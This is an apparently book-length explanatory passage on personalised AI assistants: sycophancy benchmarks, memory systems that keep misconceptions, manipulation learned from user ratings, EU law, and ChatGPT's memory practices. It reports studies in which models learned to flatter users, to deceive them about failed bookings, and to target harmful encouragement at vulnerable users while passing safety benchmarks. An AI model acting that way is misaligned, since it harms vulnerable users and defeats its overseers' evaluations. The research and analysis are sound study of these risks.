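Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested whether a user profile's content affects sycophancy, or whether having any profile is enough. Their test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages written in the voices of invented people and designed to tempt a model into endorsing something it shouldn't. When a one-paragraph profile of the message's supposed writer came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. A profile of someone else had little effect. The increase varied widely by model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

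In this test, information about the person did matter, probably because the messages exploit particular traits, such as expertise that the user stretches to cover another field, and the matching profile confirms the trait. The conflicts in the study by Jain and colleagues were unrelated to the participants' traits. Nora's case is closer to SycoDrift, because a profile that records an enthusiasm for natural remedies would be directly relevant to her question about juice.

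The models were no more careful when the stakes were higher. The matching profile added 6.99 points where wrong agreement could do serious harm and 6.94 where the harm would be moderate. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those whose writers invited criticism.

The profile had less effect, adding only 3.87 points, when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding separated it from the message.

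These figures probably overstate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. Invented users state their views more plainly than real ones, and every message was designed to elicit sycophancy. A single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored all the models, including itself. In a check of the scoring method on 299 answers, it matched the human majority on 275 and labeled the other 24 sycophantic when the humans did not. That bias inflates the absolute rates more than the differences between conditions, so the comparison between matching and mismatched profiles is more reliable.

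### When memory keeps the mistake and loses the correction

A memory system can make matters worse before the assistant has started on its answer. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built a benchmark called MIST from questions in science, medicine and everyday morals. For each question, two language models acted out a conversation in which the user voiced a misconception and the assistant responded. A memory system stored notes on the conversation, and a model then answered the original question with those notes in its prompt. The measure is

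$$P(y = y^* \mid y^0 = \hat{y})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the correct answer, $y^0$ is the model's answer without any context, $y^*$ is the wrong answer that the misconception favours, and $y$ is the answer with context. It gives the share of initially correct answers that switched to the user's mistake.

With the whole conversation in its prompt, GPT-5.2 changed its answer on 1.1% of the science and medical questions and 5.7% of the moral ones. With notes from a commercial memory system instead, it changed its answer on 2.6% to 3.7% of the science and medical questions and 18.1% to 41.2% of the moral ones, depending on which of three systems wrote the notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 1.6% of the moral questions with the whole conversation and 40.2% with notes from Mem0, the worst of the three systems. The source dataset had left out controversial norms, so the moral questions were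 not open dilemmas.

Bensal and colleagues trace most of the increase to the extraction step, which saves short statements from the user's side and discards the assistant's objections. In Nora's case, the system might store "believes a juice week clears toxins" and lose the three sentences explaining why it doesn't. When the simulated assistant criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate on the moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. It fell to 6.9% when the user then accepted the criticism, so that the correction appeared in something the user had said.

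Besides strong beliefs, *PersistBench* (2026) covers notes about a user's self-image and claims of expertise, which can also bias an answer to an objective question. A note that Nora "knows a lot about nutrition" might therefore bias an answer as much as the belief itself.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) counts sycophancy as one of three faults it calls over-personalisation. The other two are bringing up irrelevant personal details and giving much the same personalised answer to different questions. Across 1,700 test items, adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. The drop is hard to interpret because a model with no memory has no personal details to bring up, so it scores almost perfectly on avoiding irrelevant ones.

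The items on false factual claims make a fairer comparison. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these claims fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave stored notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. The systems retrieved notes even when none was relevant.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to leave out the profile when someone asks a factual question. Sun and colleagues tested a more selective version. Their system compares the model's internal state with and without the user's history, and a small classifier estimates the risk that the history is distorting a fact. If the risk is high, the system removes the history's effect on the internal state. In three small models that retrieved past conversations, this raised accuracy on factual questions from between 9% and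 40% to 81%, but lowered accuracy on questions about the user by 4 to 10 points. A gentler version, which made smaller adjustments when the risk was low, lowered accuracy on questions about the user by less than 3 points and kept factual accuracy at around 80%.

However, the test questions divided cleanly into two halves, one that required the user's history and one that had nothing to do with it. Whether a week of juice is safe for Nora is a factual question, and the answer depends on her diabetes. Withholding her profile would remove both her false belief and the one fact that makes it dangerous, her diabetes.

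Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation avoids that loss. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. In the table, the first two columns give the share of correct answers that switched to the user's mistake, and the third gives accuracy on a separate recall test.

| Version of Mem0 | Science and medicine | Morals | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that notes may contain misconceptions | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
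| Assistant's turns included | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides instead of notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The gains are large and don't reduce recall, except for a slight loss with the warning. But the researchers relabelled the assistant's turns as the user's to include them, so the notes often recorded a misconception and its correction as conflicting opinions held by the user. They describe this as a probe, not something to deploy. The method doesn't reconcile new information with old, so the summaries would probably get worse as conversations accumulate. Even with the best version, the rate on moral questions was about twice the 6.1% produced by the full conversation.

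Filtering notes after retrieval worked less well in Hu and colleagues' tests. The methods that reduced over-personalisation most, by up to 20%, also lowered scores on a test of useful memory by up to 8.5%.

A third approach separates style from belief. A memory system could label "prefers short answers" as style, "has diabetes" as a fact about Nora and "believes juice clears toxins" as a belief. It could then let style affect the wording, let facts affect the advice and never treat a belief as evidence. In a factorised reward model, the developer could leave agreement out of the features that vary between users. This would only partly solve the problem, because the model would record some of a user's preference for agreement as a preference for brevity, and the system would favour answers too short to contain a warning.

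Training a model's style can also change what it says in ways that labels won't catch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), which found that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy. Conversely, reducing sycophancy by changing a model internally can make it agree less with true statements. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) examined steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it writes. Steering away from sycophancy also lowered the model's agreement with correct statements of hard facts, and the drop was larger where sycophancy had been rare. Agreement fell by 30% when the prompt was neutrally worded, where the model had been sycophantic only 5% of the time, and by 3% when the wording was casual, where it had been sycophantic 93% of the time.

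A safer approach is to settle the content before the style. The assistant would draft an answer from the question and the relevant facts about Nora, without her beliefs or past ratings, and then shorten it to suit her. Jain and colleagues suggest that a model might detect its own sycophancy by comparing its answer with one written without context. The assistant could similarly compare its draft with the shortened version. It has to check the final text because the sentence about diabetes is the kind of detail that gets lost when an answer is cut to 40 words.

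## When fitting a user becomes manipulation

An assistant that only agrees with Nora about juice leaves her plan as it was, but one that has learned what sways her could also change the plan or talk her out of dropping it. Manipulation means influencing a person by exploiting weaknesses, such as fear, loneliness or a need for approval, or by bypassing their judgement. This definition concerns the method rather than the result, so an assistant could manipulate Nora into something that is good for her, and could do so without anybody intending it.

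### Persuasion, flattery and help

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) to explain what the EU's AI Act bans. The guidelines describe manipulation as mostly covert, leading people to decisions they might not have made if they had known what was influencing them. Persuasion is open, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it, though it can appeal to emotion as well as reason.

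Suppose Nora asks whether she can skip a diabetes check-up. The assistant has stored that she is afraid of going blind, so it first mentions that poorly controlled diabetes can damage the eyes. This is persuasion if the assistant states the risk accurately and Nora would still find it a good reason after learning why it came first. It is manipulation if the assistant exaggerates the risk or waits to mention it until she is too frightened to think. Asking whether she would still accept the reason after learning this doesn't settle every case, because people sometimes see exactly how someone is manipulating them and give in anyway. The AI Act's ban can cover those cases too.

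Sycophancy goes along with what a user already thinks, while manipulation changes what she decides, but a single answer can do both. On the third day of her juice week, Nora says that she feels dizzy and might stop. If the assistant replies that someone as determined as she is wouldn't quit now, it is still flattering her about her plan, but it is also using her wish for approval to keep her doing something she was about to give up.

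Helpful tailoring serves the user's goals by means the user could accept. Nora wants to keep up her swimming, and the assistant has found that she goes more often when it mentions that her friend will be disappointed if she doesn't. If she asked for that sort of push, she has chosen it, much as people ask a friend to nag them. But if the assistant found this tactic by trial and error and never told her, it is using her guilt without her agreement, which is manipulation by the definition used here, even though she is fitter as a result.

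### Why approval can reward manipulation

A personalised assistant may learn to manipulate its user if training rewards it for her approval or for the time she spends with it. Such training teaches the system what influences her. Some users will approve of things that harm them, so the system learns to do those things to them.

Suppose that 2% of users rate an answer that encourages a harmful habit at 1 and an honest answer at 0.2, while the other 98% rate encouragement at 0.1 and honesty at 0.8. A model that treats everyone alike earns an average of 0.788 by being honest and 0.118 by being encouraging, so training favours honesty. A model that can tell the two groups apart earns

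$$0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 1 = 0.804$$

by encouraging the 2% and being honest with everyone else. The uniform model would have protected the minority, because the majority's ratings outweighed theirs. Once the model can distinguish users, harming the minority raises its reward.

The first premise is true only to the extent that approval determines the reward. A company can subtract points for harmful answers, but in this example encouragement gains 0.8 points in every conversation with a vulnerable user, so the penalty must be larger than 0.8. The average gain over all users is only 0.016, which a company tracking overall satisfaction would hardly notice. A model also has to produce a harmful answer during training before that answer can be reinforced, and a model with good safety training may seldom produce one.

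The second premise almost certainly holds for at least a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that people enjoy validation, rate answers before they see the consequences, and can't see everything a system does on their behalf.

The argument also depends on the system being able to recognise the people it could exploit, a premise its short form omits. A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who judge it, so it can learn only what sways annotators in general. A personalised assistant keeps a user's history, so it can learn what sways that particular user.

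### Singling out two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues tested the argument with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their settings. The training repeated one cycle:

1. The model answers a simulated user, whose situation another model has written in advance.
2. A language model playing the user reacts to the answer, and its reaction becomes a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
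3. Training makes the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

They ran this in four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in all.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful urge, such as drug use | Supporting the urge | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the error | Claim the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
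| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | The user's good mood after trying it | Play down the drawbacks so that more users went ahead |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues call the first result both "extreme sycophancy" and "targeted manipulation", which shows how much the two can overlap.

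In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the first setting more realistic by splitting its users into two groups. One group gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. The other group rewarded sound advice, and their descriptions implied independence. Even when the vulnerable group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in that group and to advise everyone else properly. In two situations that differed only in the user's character, the trained model encouraged one user and gave the other sensible advice.

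Standard safety tests did not detect this. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, because nothing in them resembled the users it had learned to exploit. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even at 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Asking the model to reason before answering did not help, because in its reasoning it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

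No real people took part in the experiment. In most settings, the same small model played both the assistant and the user who rated it, and the researchers scripted how vulnerable users would react. They therefore assumed that some people reward harmful answers and tested what training would then produce. Williams and colleagues reply that this needs to be true of only a tiny minority. That fairly defends the assumption, but it doesn't show that a deployed system could identify those people from ordinary conversation, without a description of each user. The effect did persist when the descriptions no longer called the vulnerable users gullible, so the model could use other cues.

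The researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose there too. They judged a trial on real users too costly and ethically doubtful. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year as the closest evidence from real people. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about whether answers were correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 later showed that a deployed model trained partly on thumbs-up ratings could urge people to act impulsively. OpenAI reported no sign that the model had treated vulnerable users differently, so the incident supports the first half of the argument but gives no evidence that models target vulnerable users.

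Nora's 20 conversations would never be enough for a system to discover a manipulative tactic by trial and error. The first setting alone used 76,800 opening situations. The tactics would come from training on everyone's ratings, and her small dataset would only have to show which tactic works on her. An enthusiasm for natural remedies and a warm reply to praise might be enough to show this. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if each user has a separate adapter. The system then wouldn't have to recognise the vulnerable user, because it would be trying to raise only her ratings.

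### How much personal data adds to persuasion

All of this assumes that knowing a user helps a system persuade her, and experiments have produced conflicting estimates of how much it helps. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic demographic facts about its opponent. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than participants who debated a human. Someone with a 50% chance of being swayed by a human would therefore have about a 65% chance of being swayed by GPT-4 with these facts. Without them, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31).

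Both results compare GPT-4 with human debaters. Measuring the value of the demographic facts would require comparing the version of GPT-4 that had them with the version that did not. The two results therefore don't establish how much difference the facts made, even though one result is clear and the other is not.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared personalisation with other ways to make a model persuasive, in three experiments covering 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting up to 27%. These gains are relative, so a 51% gain would turn a 10-point shift in opinion into one of about 15 points. Personalisation and larger models had smaller effects. Training and prompting worked by getting models to supply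 more information, and where they increased persuasion they also made the models' claims less accurate. A model can therefore mislead people effectively without any information about them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

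Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as personalisation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which messages tailored to up to nine personal attributes did no better than one well-written generic message. It also reports that conversations in which GPT-4 argued against each participant's own conspiracy belief reduced that belief by about 21%, an effect that lasted at least two months. That figure is for the whole conversation, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of personalisation. Still, knowing why someone believes something is more useful in an argument than knowing their age. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) likewise suggests that studies conflict because some personalise from demographics and others from people's initial opinions.

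A conversation also supplies personal data. After a few exchanges, even a model with no profile can use what the user has said and which arguments have failed, so an "unpersonalised" conversation is already partly personalised. This probably helps explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found a small gain from personalisation. A stored profile would matter more when the user doesn't volunteer the useful fact, such as that Nora gives in when someone praises her willpower.

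The figures in all these experiments are averages, which can hide large effects on a small minority like the one Williams and colleagues simulated. An average shift of 1 point could mean everyone moved by 1 point, or that 2% of people moved by 50 points and the rest did not move. The experiments also mostly measured opinions on public questions, where people have often already heard the arguments. None tested whether an assistant that someone consults every day could keep her on a diet that was making her ill.

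### What the AI Act prohibits

Manipulation is the first on the short list of practices that the AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans outright. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so heavy, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly.

Suppose Nora's assistant learned from millions of ratings that people who like natural remedies give encouraging answers high ratings. It urges her to push through the dizziness, and she ends up in hospital. The company never wanted this. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions are all met and there is a plausible causal link between them.

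The ban applies only if the company placed the system on the market, put it into service or used it. This is easy to show for a public assistant. The ban covers businesses that deploy someone else's system as well as the company that provides it.

The prohibition applies only if the system also uses a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission reads "purposefully" as describing the technique's objective aim, rather than anyone's intent. It expressly includes systems that learn to manipulate people because manipulation can game human feedback, even if the provider didn't intend this. Behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, provided the company took appropriate steps to prevent and limit likely harm. One strange answer might qualify, but a habit that training reinforced because it earned good ratings is much harder to call incidental.

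Deception requires false or misleading information that is meant to deceive people and influence what they do, or that has this effect. A model's ordinary factual errors may fall outside the ban if the company has warned users about them and built in safeguards. The Commission is less lenient when a company intends or deploys the system for sensitive areas such as health. It is debatable whether this includes a general assistant that answers Nora's medical questions.

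The technique must then have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make one they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider an average member of the affected group. That standard would not protect Nora, because the average user would have stopped on feeling dizzy. But when the manipulation is closely tailored, the Commission allows authorities to consider a specific individual instead. Nora's message that she was thinking of stopping would be strong evidence that she would otherwise have stopped.

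Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its severity and duration count, as does the person's vulnerability. A hospital stay would qualify, but a wasted week and some hunger probably would not. For this reason, the trick with the swimming friend falls outside the ban, however little Nora knew about it. The authority would also ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If the system had stored "has diabetes", the company could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

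In a Commission example close to this case, a well-being chatbot exploits individual weaknesses and gets some users to exercise without rest or water, and one of them has a heart attack. The Commission considers such a chatbot prohibited if the provider took no appropriate preventive measures, even if the provider did not intend the outcome.

The outcome for Nora's company would therefore depend heavily on what counts as an appropriate measure. Following good industry practice helps, but Williams and colleagues found that safety training, filters and public benchmarks could all leave targeted manipulation in place, so a company could run every usual test in good faith and still miss it. But the experiment has been public since 2024 and the GPT-4o episode since 2025, so a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings will struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. It could reasonably be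 expected to inspect the conversations of users who seem dependent or easily led, because manipulation of those users doesn't show up in average scores.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities that are due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same conditions on distortion and harm as Article 5(1)(a), but doesn't require proof of an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The list of vulnerabilities is closed. The Commission says that loneliness and personal grievances don't count as a specific social or economic situation, though exploiting them may still breach Article 5(1)(a). Diabetes might count as a disability, since the Commission's description includes long-term physical impairments. But Nora's diabetes made the advice dangerous without making her easier to sway. The system exploited a false belief and a liking for praise, and neither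 is due to her illness. A system that learns from individual feedback will find whatever weakness a person has, so cases will usually have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that both bans set a high threshold and contain highly subjective elements. The bans catch the worst cases, but an assistant that nudges Nora into a longer subscription, or into another hour of chat she'll regret, would rarely cause enough harm to meet that threshold.

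### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law sets a lower bar. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already forbids businesses to mislead or pressure consumers in ways that are merely likely to lead them into decisions they would not otherwise make. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

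Article 10 of the proposal would forbid any trader to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would not depend on significant harm. The Digital Services Act already has a similarly worded ban, but it covers only online platforms. It is untested whether a chatbot's learned habit counts as "operating" an interface, but a company that keeps running the chatbot after complaints would struggle to argue that it doesn't.

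Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also states that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". An assistant that played on Nora's loneliness to keep her talking could therefore break the rules even if she bought nothing. The proposal's list of vulnerabilities is more open than the AI Act's, since it includes a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This could cover bereavement, but probably not a mild weakness for flattery.

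Article 12 would ban advertising targeted through profiling if the profile uses special category data, such as Nora's diabetes, or if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the person targeted is a minor. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A juice company that aimed its advertisements at Nora's faith in natural remedies might therefore escape Article 12, though the general rules on unfair practices would still apply. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written by an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users.

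The EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September 2026, deals with emotional dependence more directly, but only for minors. It would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A company checking whether its assistant had begun to manipulate an adult like Nora would face the same difficulty, and it would have to examine her conversations closely.

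## What deployed assistants record about their users

An assistant learns about Nora from what she states, what she reveals in passing and what it infers. She states a preference when she asks for short answers, and she revealed her diabetes while asking about something else. If the system notes "interested in natural remedies" after her question about juice, that is an inference and may be wrong.

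Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives an example of a wrong inference. Hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. He can correct Gemini, but only if he finds out what it has assumed. According to Mikhail Parakhin, whom the developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes without comment, Microsoft's Bing first planned to let people see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles after people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies".

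### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

ChatGPT saves memories with an internal tool called bio, which has left traces in the data that users can download. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used these traces to study 80 regular ChatGPT users recruited on the site Prolific. Each participant obtained their data under the GDPR's right of access and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 participants, and the researchers could match each entry to the message that triggered it.

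They searched those messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found a request in only 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT created the other 96% of entries without a request that the search could detect. The trigger words listed in the paper are English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests, though it would have to have missed hundreds to raise that 4% substantially.

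The researchers used GPT-4o to check each entry against the GDPR's definitions of personal data and special category data. It classified 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data. Health was the most common sensitive subject, and 35% of participants had health information stored in memory.

These percentages are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, and on average they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time. Agreement of 74% is low for labels this uncommon. If the true rates were 28% and 7%, answering "no" every time would be right in 72% of cases on one label and 93% on the other, an average of about 82%. So either GPT-4o's labels contain many errors, or the researchers found personal data at a quite different rate. The paper doesn't report whether GPT-4o applied the labels too often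 or too rarely.

The 28% also looks too low under the GDPR's broad definition of personal data. Every entry belonged to somebody's account, so "Prefers short answers" is personal data as surely as Nora's name is. On that reading the share is close to 100%, and the 28% measures only how many entries contain an obviously identifying detail. Names appeared in 41% of the entries that GPT-4o marked as personal data, and details of economic, social or cultural identity in 40%. The 7% figure for special category data is more useful because that class is narrower, though it is subject to the same labelling errors.

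GPT-4o also checked the entries for psychological information, using seven categories from research on how people understand each other's minds. It found at least one category in 52% of entries, and on this task it agreed with the researchers 93% of the time. Some of these entries are intimate, such as one recording a user's fear of failure in career decisions and another recording that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family. But 73% of the psychological entries fell under "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences, so a preference for short answers would count.

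Dash and colleagues argue that ChatGPT records lasting traits more often than passing states, because desires and intentions far outnumber emotions and perceptions in its entries about users. But these categories don't show how long something lasts. Nora's wish for a short answer on the bus is a desire, and it ends when she gets off. Showing that the entries describe lasting traits would require checking them against the same people months later.

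### How faithful the entries were

The paper's summary describes 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users said, but the figure measures word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history. That history included earlier memories, so an old mistake could make a new one look better grounded. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

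A better measure is whether each entry follows from what the user wrote. GPT-4o judged that 77% of entries restated or paraphrased the user, 14% were logical inferences, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. The researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with these ratings about 94% of the time. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files, which GPT-4o couldn't see. In other cases, ChatGPT inferred too much from what the user wrote. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

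The result is more favourable than that of Zhang, Liu and August, who found that human annotators often rejected statements that models had extracted about users from real ChatGPT logs. The difference may be partly due to the standard used to judge the statements. GPT-4o accepted as a logical inference that someone who wanted cheap meals for more energy "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". Although this is a fair reading of one request, it is a poor guide to what the same person will want a year later.

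The sample limits how far these figures apply to other users. Nearly three-quarters of the participants were men, two-thirds were under 35, and almost all lived in the United States or Europe. Each had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which gave ChatGPT more to save. They had also agreed to show researchers their chat history, which people with the most sensitive histories were probably the least willing to do.

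Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a less revealing version. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test of about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the new versions more private, and the answers stayed similar in most cases. The method suits questions whose answer doesn't depend on who is asking. If Nora asked in general terms whether a week of juice is safe, the assistant wouldn't store her diabetes in memory, but it also might not give her the warning she needs.

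### Health information in 7,051 memory updates

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated part of this work on a larger scale and in different countries. They studied 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 766 of whom had memory entries. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found that 4.64% of 7,051 updates followed such a request. This is close to the earlier 4%, which suggests that missed requests in other languages had not distorted that figure much.

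Their health figures need more care, because two of them conflict. A language model, Llama 3.3, classed 41% of the entries as health disclosures, though 62% of those were details such as age, gender or occupation. It also gave 82% of all entries its lowest risk score, which it was told to use only for text with no personal health data. By that measure, at most 18% of entries contained any. A stricter count, limited to symptoms, stigmatised conditions, patient identifiers and the names of doctors or hospitals, gives 515 entries, or 7.3%. Dash and colleagues found health information in roughly 4%.

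Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory selectively turns passing symptoms into permanent traits. In one of their examples, which have details altered for privacy, ChatGPT records that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough", and a note like that can stay in memory after the cough has gone. However, the totals don't show that such material is more common in memory than in conversations. High-risk disclosures made up 3.6% of both conversations and memory entries. Symptoms accounted for 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, so if anything, ChatGPT seems to have left out many symptoms.

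### Comparing the findings with OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's pages give different accounts of how saved memories arise. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes them as details that users have "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. In both studies, about one entry in twenty fit this description. The main help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, adds that ChatGPT may also save context it considers useful. The policy therefore allows automatic saving, but someone who read only the shorter description would misunderstand how most entries arise.

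OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT is trained not to proactively remember sensitive details, such as health, unless the user explicitly asks. This can be checked roughly against the studies' data. In one study, about 143 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive, but the participants made only 84 requests. Even if every request had concerned sensitive information, about 60 sensitive entries would remain unrequested. The same calculation for Zaman and Hoque's data leaves nearly 190 of the 515 health entries unrequested. Labelling errors could lower these numbers, but most requests were probably about something else, which would raise them.

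This shows that users can't rely on the training to keep health information out of memory. ChatGPT might have saved far more of it without the training, but neither study could observe that. The main help page is now more cautious and warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory" if users share it.

### How memory works now

Both studies describe a system that OpenAI has since largely replaced. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. A year later, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that learns from many past conversations at once. In June 2026 it launched a version that keeps a continually updated picture of the user. After a trip, the process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This should reduce the problem of outdated memories such as the cough.

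The new design also makes memory harder to inspect. Under the old one, each note was a sentence that Nora could read and delete, but now she sees a summary, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view that may leave things out. A list of sources can appear under an answer, but it may not show everything that shaped the answer. Some users can still switch back to the old list. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they can tell, the data export no longer contains memory entries. If so, researchers can't repeat these studies in the same way on the new system, regardless of what the right of access entitles users to.

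OpenAI says the new system can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Custom instructions, which are directions the user writes herself, are the clearest case of stated information. An inbox is at the other extreme because it also contains what other people have written about her.

The controls have limits that are easy to miss:

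- "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often. It doesn't delete the source.
- Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the memory leaves the conversation in place.
- Turning memory off keeps past chats, and ChatGPT may learn from them again if the user turns it back on.
- A temporary chat creates no memories, unless the user saves it as a regular chat.

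To remove the record of her diabetes, Nora would have to delete the saved note and the conversation where she mentioned it, then check the summary, her files and any connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. It may also use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user has turned this off.

Defaults matter because many people never change them. A September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describes a new default for people in the United States who connect their medical records or Apple Health data. ChatGPT can now use this information when relevant without asking each time, although it still asks before sensitive actions such as emailing it to somebody. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of these users had already chosen that setting, but the default also covers new users who might have chosen differently.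 OpenAI doesn't use connected health records to train its foundation models or to target advertisements.

Gemini's equivalent is called Personal Intelligence. Google explains that it uses whichever of a user's custom instructions, past chats and connected Google apps could help with the question. The apps include Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Users choose whether to connect them, and Google does not train the models on their Gmail or Photos, according to Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide*. Gemini tries to indicate which information it used, and users can ask when it doesn't. Connecting Gmail or Photos could give Gemini years of material about someone who has never chatted with it.

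Less is known about how Claude, Anthropic's assistant, compares. Dash and colleagues list it among the assistants that retain information between conversations. Zaman and Hoque describe it as relying mainly on material that users manage themselves, such as project files and custom instructions, but the paper they cite for this is about Claude Code, a programming tool. They also found no memory field in their exports from Claude or Gemini, so they could not check the description against their own data.

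### What Europeans get later or not at all

Nora lives in Ireland, where some of these features arrived late and others haven't arrived. In the table, Europe means the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the United Kingdom, except where a row is more specific.

| Feature | Available elsewhere | In Europe |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories, paid users | 2024 | Left out at first |
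| ChatGPT memory of past chats, paid users | April 2025 | Left out at first |
| ChatGPT memory of past chats, free users | June 2025 | June 2025, but only if the user turns it on |
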